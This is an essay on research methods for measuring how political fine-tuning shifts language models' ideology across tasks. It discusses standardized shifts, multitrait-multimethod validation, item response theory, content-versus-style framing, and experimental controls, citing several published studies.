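| Summaries, judge's score from 0 (right) to 1 (left) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The mean shift measures how far training moved a model overall. Both models have a mean shift of 0.6, so they would look equal in a paper that reported only the mean, even though A's summaries did not move right at all.

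A moved towards the target on three tasks and B on all four, so counting signs shows the difference in direction. But the count doesn't measure the size of the shifts, and with so few tasks it is weak evidence. If the signs were random, all four shifts would be positive one time in 16, and at least three would be positive five times in 16. Graham and colleagues use a stricter count, called breadth, which includes only significant shifts.

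The standard deviation of the four shifts measures how evenly the training worked across tasks. It is about 0.57 for A and 0.08 for B. It needs to be reported with the mean, because a model that training had not changed would have a standard deviation of zero and look perfectly consistent.

Each shift also has a margin of error. If the standard error were 0.15 on every task, A's −0.1 would be indistinguishable from zero. It would be fair to conclude that the training did not carry over to summaries, but not that it pushed them to the left. Errors of that size alone would produce a spread of about 0.15, so B's shifts agree as closely as the tests can detect. Removing the same amount of noise from A's spread of 0.57 only reduces it to $\sqrt{0.57^2 - 0.15^2} \approx 0.55$.

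### How the common unit can mislead

Dividing by the spread over items puts the tasks in the same unit but doesn't make them fully comparable. A vote is either yes or no, which makes $\sigma_t$ large and limits how far the score can move. The starting model backed 40% of conservative bills, so even a model that backed all of them would have a shift of only 1.2. The maximum shift on the survey is 2.6. Model A's shift was therefore a third of the maximum on votes and almost half the maximum on the survey. Its standardized shift was three times as large on the survey as on votes, but as a fraction of the maximum it was only about 1.4 times as large.

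The unit also depends on which items the researchers chose. With survey questions that the starting model answered more alike, giving a spread of 0.5, the same move from 2.4 to 3.6 would count as a shift of 2.4 instead of 1.2. If the starting model answers "neutral" to nearly everything, the spread is close to zero and almost any training will seem to have an enormous effect. The mean also depends on the mix of tasks. Three more questionnaires with shifts of 1.2 would raise A's mean from 0.6 to 0.86 while adding very little information. Averaging similar tasks first, and then averaging the groups, avoids this.

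In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado scored 28 models on their use of partisan phrases, the slant of their policy recommendations, their sentiment towards public figures, and their questionnaire results. For each of these four methods, he subtracted the average over models and divided by a different spread, the standard deviation over models. He then averaged the four results. This suits ranking models but is less suitable for measuring a shift, because adding or removing a model changes the unit. Rozado also notes that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

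Averaging can hide a weak result on one method, as his two partisan models show. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT had the most extreme combined scores, and both clearly matched their intended side on three of the four methods. The fourth compared their wording with 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases, but RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

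Rozado suggests that RightWingGPT may have had the milder slant, or that Republican phrases may be less common in everyday language. In the second case, an equal ideological shift to the right would produce a smaller change in the phrase score, and standardizing wouldn't correct that. The phrase measure works for newspapers, where its scores for 48 outlets had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of their slant, but a measure can rank outlets well and still be less sensitive on one side.

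Distances between real political actors can serve as a unit that depends on neither the items nor the other models. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) have models vote on real parliamentary motions, then place both the models and the parties on two dimensions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists rate European parties. A researcher could then describe a shift as, say, half the distance between two named parties, which is much easier to interpret than 0.6 standard deviations. But this works only for tasks that parties also do, such as voting.

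### Separating the ideology from the test

Even with a good common unit, two tests can agree for the wrong reason. If a model has learned to agree with whatever it reads, its scores will shift on every questionnaire that uses agree-or-disagree statements. Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to detect it.

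Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the tester wants to measure, and a method. Both affect the scores. To separate their effects, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores with one another. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy in particular.

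For language models, the traits could be positions on the economy and on immigration, and the methods could be a survey and a simulated vote. Each data point would be one model. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements.

1. Economic scores from the survey and from the votes should have a clearly positive correlation.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between economic survey scores and votes on immigration, which share neither trait nor method.
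3. It should also be higher than the one between economic and immigration scores within the survey.
4. The relationship between the two traits should follow the same pattern whichever method measures them.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose economic survey scores have a correlation of 0.6 with economic votes and 0.4 with immigration survey scores. The survey then seems to measure economic ideology to a useful degree. If the correlation between the two sets of survey scores were 0.8 instead, the survey would mostly be measuring how the models respond to surveys. But if each model leans the same way on both subjects, a high correlation between the survey scores could also reflect a real link between the traits. The experiment therefore needs some models with mixed positions, such as left on the economy and right on immigration. Most of the fine-tuning experiments instead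 trained models along a single left-right line.

It also needs many models. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.74, which is too wide to show that one correlation is larger than another. Zhao and colleagues ran a more modest alternative, the own-against-other test, which distinguishes several target groups but uses only one method.

Sakhawat and colleagues built such a matrix for off-the-shelf models from the Political Compass, 8 Values and SapplyValues questionnaires. The economic scores passed easily, but the Political Compass's social axis did not. One of the economic correlations was 0.92, with a published p-value of about $10^{-28}$. With one data point for each of the study's 33 models, the p-value would have been about $10^{-14}$, so the calculation probably included several data points per model.

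Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. The three questionnaires are very similar methods, since all were online and had fixed options, so their agreement is evidence of reliability more than validity. Scores on the study's one different task, labelling the slant of news articles, had no significant relationship with the questionnaire scores.

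Tests may disagree about a shift even when models' positions on them are highly correlated. Sakhawat and colleagues also compared two instructed Llama-3 models with their base versions. The table gives each model's change from its base version.

| Questionnaire and axis | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic (negative is left) | −0.37 | −3.75 |
| SapplyValues, economic (negative is left) | −1.00 | −4.00 |
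| 8 Values, equality (positive is left) | +21.2 | +15.4 |
| Political Compass, social (positive is authoritarian) | +3.29 | +1.59 |
| SapplyValues, progressive (positive is progressive) | +2.19 | +5.93 |

Both Llama models moved left on all three economic measures. The larger model moved ten times as far as the smaller one on the Political Compass, but the smaller one moved further on 8 Values. On the social measures, both models became more progressive and more authoritarian, even though more progressive off-the-shelf models tend to score as less authoritarian on the Political Compass. This comparison covers only two models and involves general instruction training instead of political fine-tuning, but it is still a reason to build the matrix from shifts when the question concerns training.

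### Item response theory

A standardized shift gives every item in a task the same weight. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use, instead estimates how much each item reveals. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model gives the right-leaning response to item $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's position, $\beta_i$ is the position at which the two responses are equally likely, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the item separates models on either side of that point. Test designers call $\beta_i$ the difficulty and $\alpha_i$ the discrimination.

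This could make very different raw shifts comparable. In an invented example, a survey question has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and a bill has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If training moves a model from $\theta = 0.5$ to $\theta = 1.5$, its chance of a right-leaning answer to the question rises from 62% to 82%, and its chance of voting for the bill rises from 27% to 73%. The vote changed more than twice as much, but the same shift in $\theta$ explains both changes. If the chance of voting for the bill had stayed at 27%, no single value of $\theta$ could explain both results, and the shift would be inconsistent.

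Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied this theory to one task, in which models responded to 105 political statements. They fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version, in the American sense, of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and kept the two original models for comparison. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model, Mistral-Small, sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or marked them as "prefer not to answer".

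The analysis has two stages. The first uses the two-parameter formula, with "prefers not to answer" in place of the right-leaning response, to estimate how strongly a model avoids taking sides. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow probabilities below 0 or above 1.) The second stage uses only the remaining responses to estimate a separate left-right position. It allows unequal steps between levels, so the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" can differ from the distance from "disagree" to "agree".

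Training changed the refusal rates dramatically.

| Family | Starting model | Left-trained | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Counting refusals as neutral answers would make this change look like a change of ideology. Suppose that the starting GPT-3.5 and the left-trained version both took the left's side in 80% of the responses where they took a side. With left as −1, right as 1 and a refusal as 0, the starting model would score −0.04 and the trained one −0.60, even though they leaned left equally when they answered. Separating the stages prevents this error. Both shifts are worth reporting, since a model that starts taking sides has changed in a way that matters to users.

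Refusals still cause problems after the separation. The starting GPT-3.5 gave a usable answer about 820 times out of 11,025, and it may have answered mostly the least contentious statements. Its left-right position is therefore based on a much smaller selection of answers than the positions of the trained versions, which answered nearly everything.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed. The refusal rates support this for direct questions about political statements. Their other evidence is that both starting models scored between the left-trained and right-trained versions, which they read as overall balance. But almost any starting model would score between two versions trained in opposite directions, and the midpoint depends on how strongly each version was trained. They acknowledge that their scores are relative to the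 models used for calibration.

Each statement has 630 responses, but they come from only six calibration models, so the estimated weights largely reflect what separates these particular fine-tunes. The statements about state-funded healthcare and about the free market serving the greater good separated left from right best, but different statements might have done so with other training data. To apply the method across tasks, researchers would need dozens of trained models that had all answered the same surveys and voted on the same bills.

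### Content and style

A single score can also combine two different changes within one text. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, separate the position a text supports from its framing. They divide framing into content (which facts and considerations appear) and style (how favourable the wording is). They asked 11 open models for 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics, without asking for an opinion.

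To score stance on ten of the topics, they also had each model write headlines openly for and against the position in question. A separate program then measured how similar each ordinary headline was to its nearest match in each set:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\text{sim}(h_i, \text{for}) - \text{sim}(h_i, \text{against})\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is one of the $n$ ordinary headlines. Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic came out neutral. For content, Bang and colleagues recorded which of 15 general frames, such as economics or morality, each headline used and which people, places and institutions it named. For style, they measured whether it described those entities positively or negatively.

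The 13-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 both scored in favour of same-sex marriage, but the larger model scored 23% and the smaller one 3.3%. The larger model mentioned legalisation in 32% of its headlines on the subject, and the smaller one in 15%. Counting only whether each score is positive or negative would treat the two models as the same, although they selected noticeably different news. Some of those headlines only report that same-sex marriages are legal in all 50 states. A true report can resemble a supportive headline, so the stance score partly measures which facts a model selects.

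The method needs one change before it can measure the effect of fine-tuning. Each model writes its own examples of the two sides, and political training may change those examples too. If a right-trained model wrote a weaker case for same-sex marriage, its ordinary headlines could score differently even if they had not changed. Comparing both models' headlines with the starting model's examples would keep the standard of comparison the same.

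When researchers combine tasks, they should standardize and average content scores and style scores separately. Training might give a model conservative vocabulary on every task but change its positions only in survey answers, much as some completions in Tam's steering experiment changed in style but not in position. A judge that gives one score for political lean could rate such a model as highly consistent.

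### Choosing tasks and controls

No formula for combining scores can compensate for a poor choice of tasks. At least one task should be absent from training, so that practice can't explain the model's result on it. Practice might explain the rankings in Paschalides and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the tasks should not ask for a political view. Otherwise the whole set may measure how a model responds when asked for its politics, however varied the formats are. News writing could be one such task. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 articles from seven models and found that a left lean persisted and that neutral articles were rare even when the opinions supplied were balanced. The models amplified their preferred view when it was in the minority but otherwise followed the majority. A test with only one mixture of opinions could therefore miss a lean or exaggerate it.

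Each task also needs more than one dataset and several wordings. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), political role prompts affected later tasks, but the effects differed by task and dataset. If a trained model's summaries of one news collection don't shift, the collection may be the reason. The same study sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings for the Political Compass Test and reported average positions with a measure of uncertainty, which is better than reporting a single position from one arbitrary prompt.

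The trained models should include a balanced version, whose score can replace $S_t$ in the standardized shift, and one trained towards the opposite side. Without the balanced version, a drift like the one Kamal and colleagues found after training on film reviews could be mistaken for ideology. The opposite version tests whether the direction of the shift depends on the content of the training data. If left-trained and right-trained models both write harsher summaries, the harshness is a side effect of training.

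Researchers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds, because a larger test can't remove chance differences between training runs. If the standardized shift varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and between items with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{item}}$, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}}$$

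for $R$ runs and $N$ items. With invented values of 0.3 and 1, one run and 400 items give a standard error of 0.30. Using 4,000 items still gives 0.30, but five runs with the original 400 items give 0.14. Most of the experiments that trained one model per condition can't say how large the first term is.

Any task that uses a judge to score free text needs more than one. The judges should come from different developers, and none should have written the training answers, because a judge may favour text that resembles its own. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the training answers and to judge. Multiple judges can still share a bias, so at least one task should not need a judge. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) warns that using language models as evaluators may compound biases. It has the tested models classify sentiment and looks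 for political bias in their answers. This task needs no judge and doesn't ask the models for a political opinion.

Finally, researchers should check general ability, and especially ability on each task. In Rozado's study, base models appeared centrist on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left by the other three methods. He suggests that their often incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire results. In a voting test, a few factual questions about each bill would show whether a fine-tuned model understood what it was voting on.
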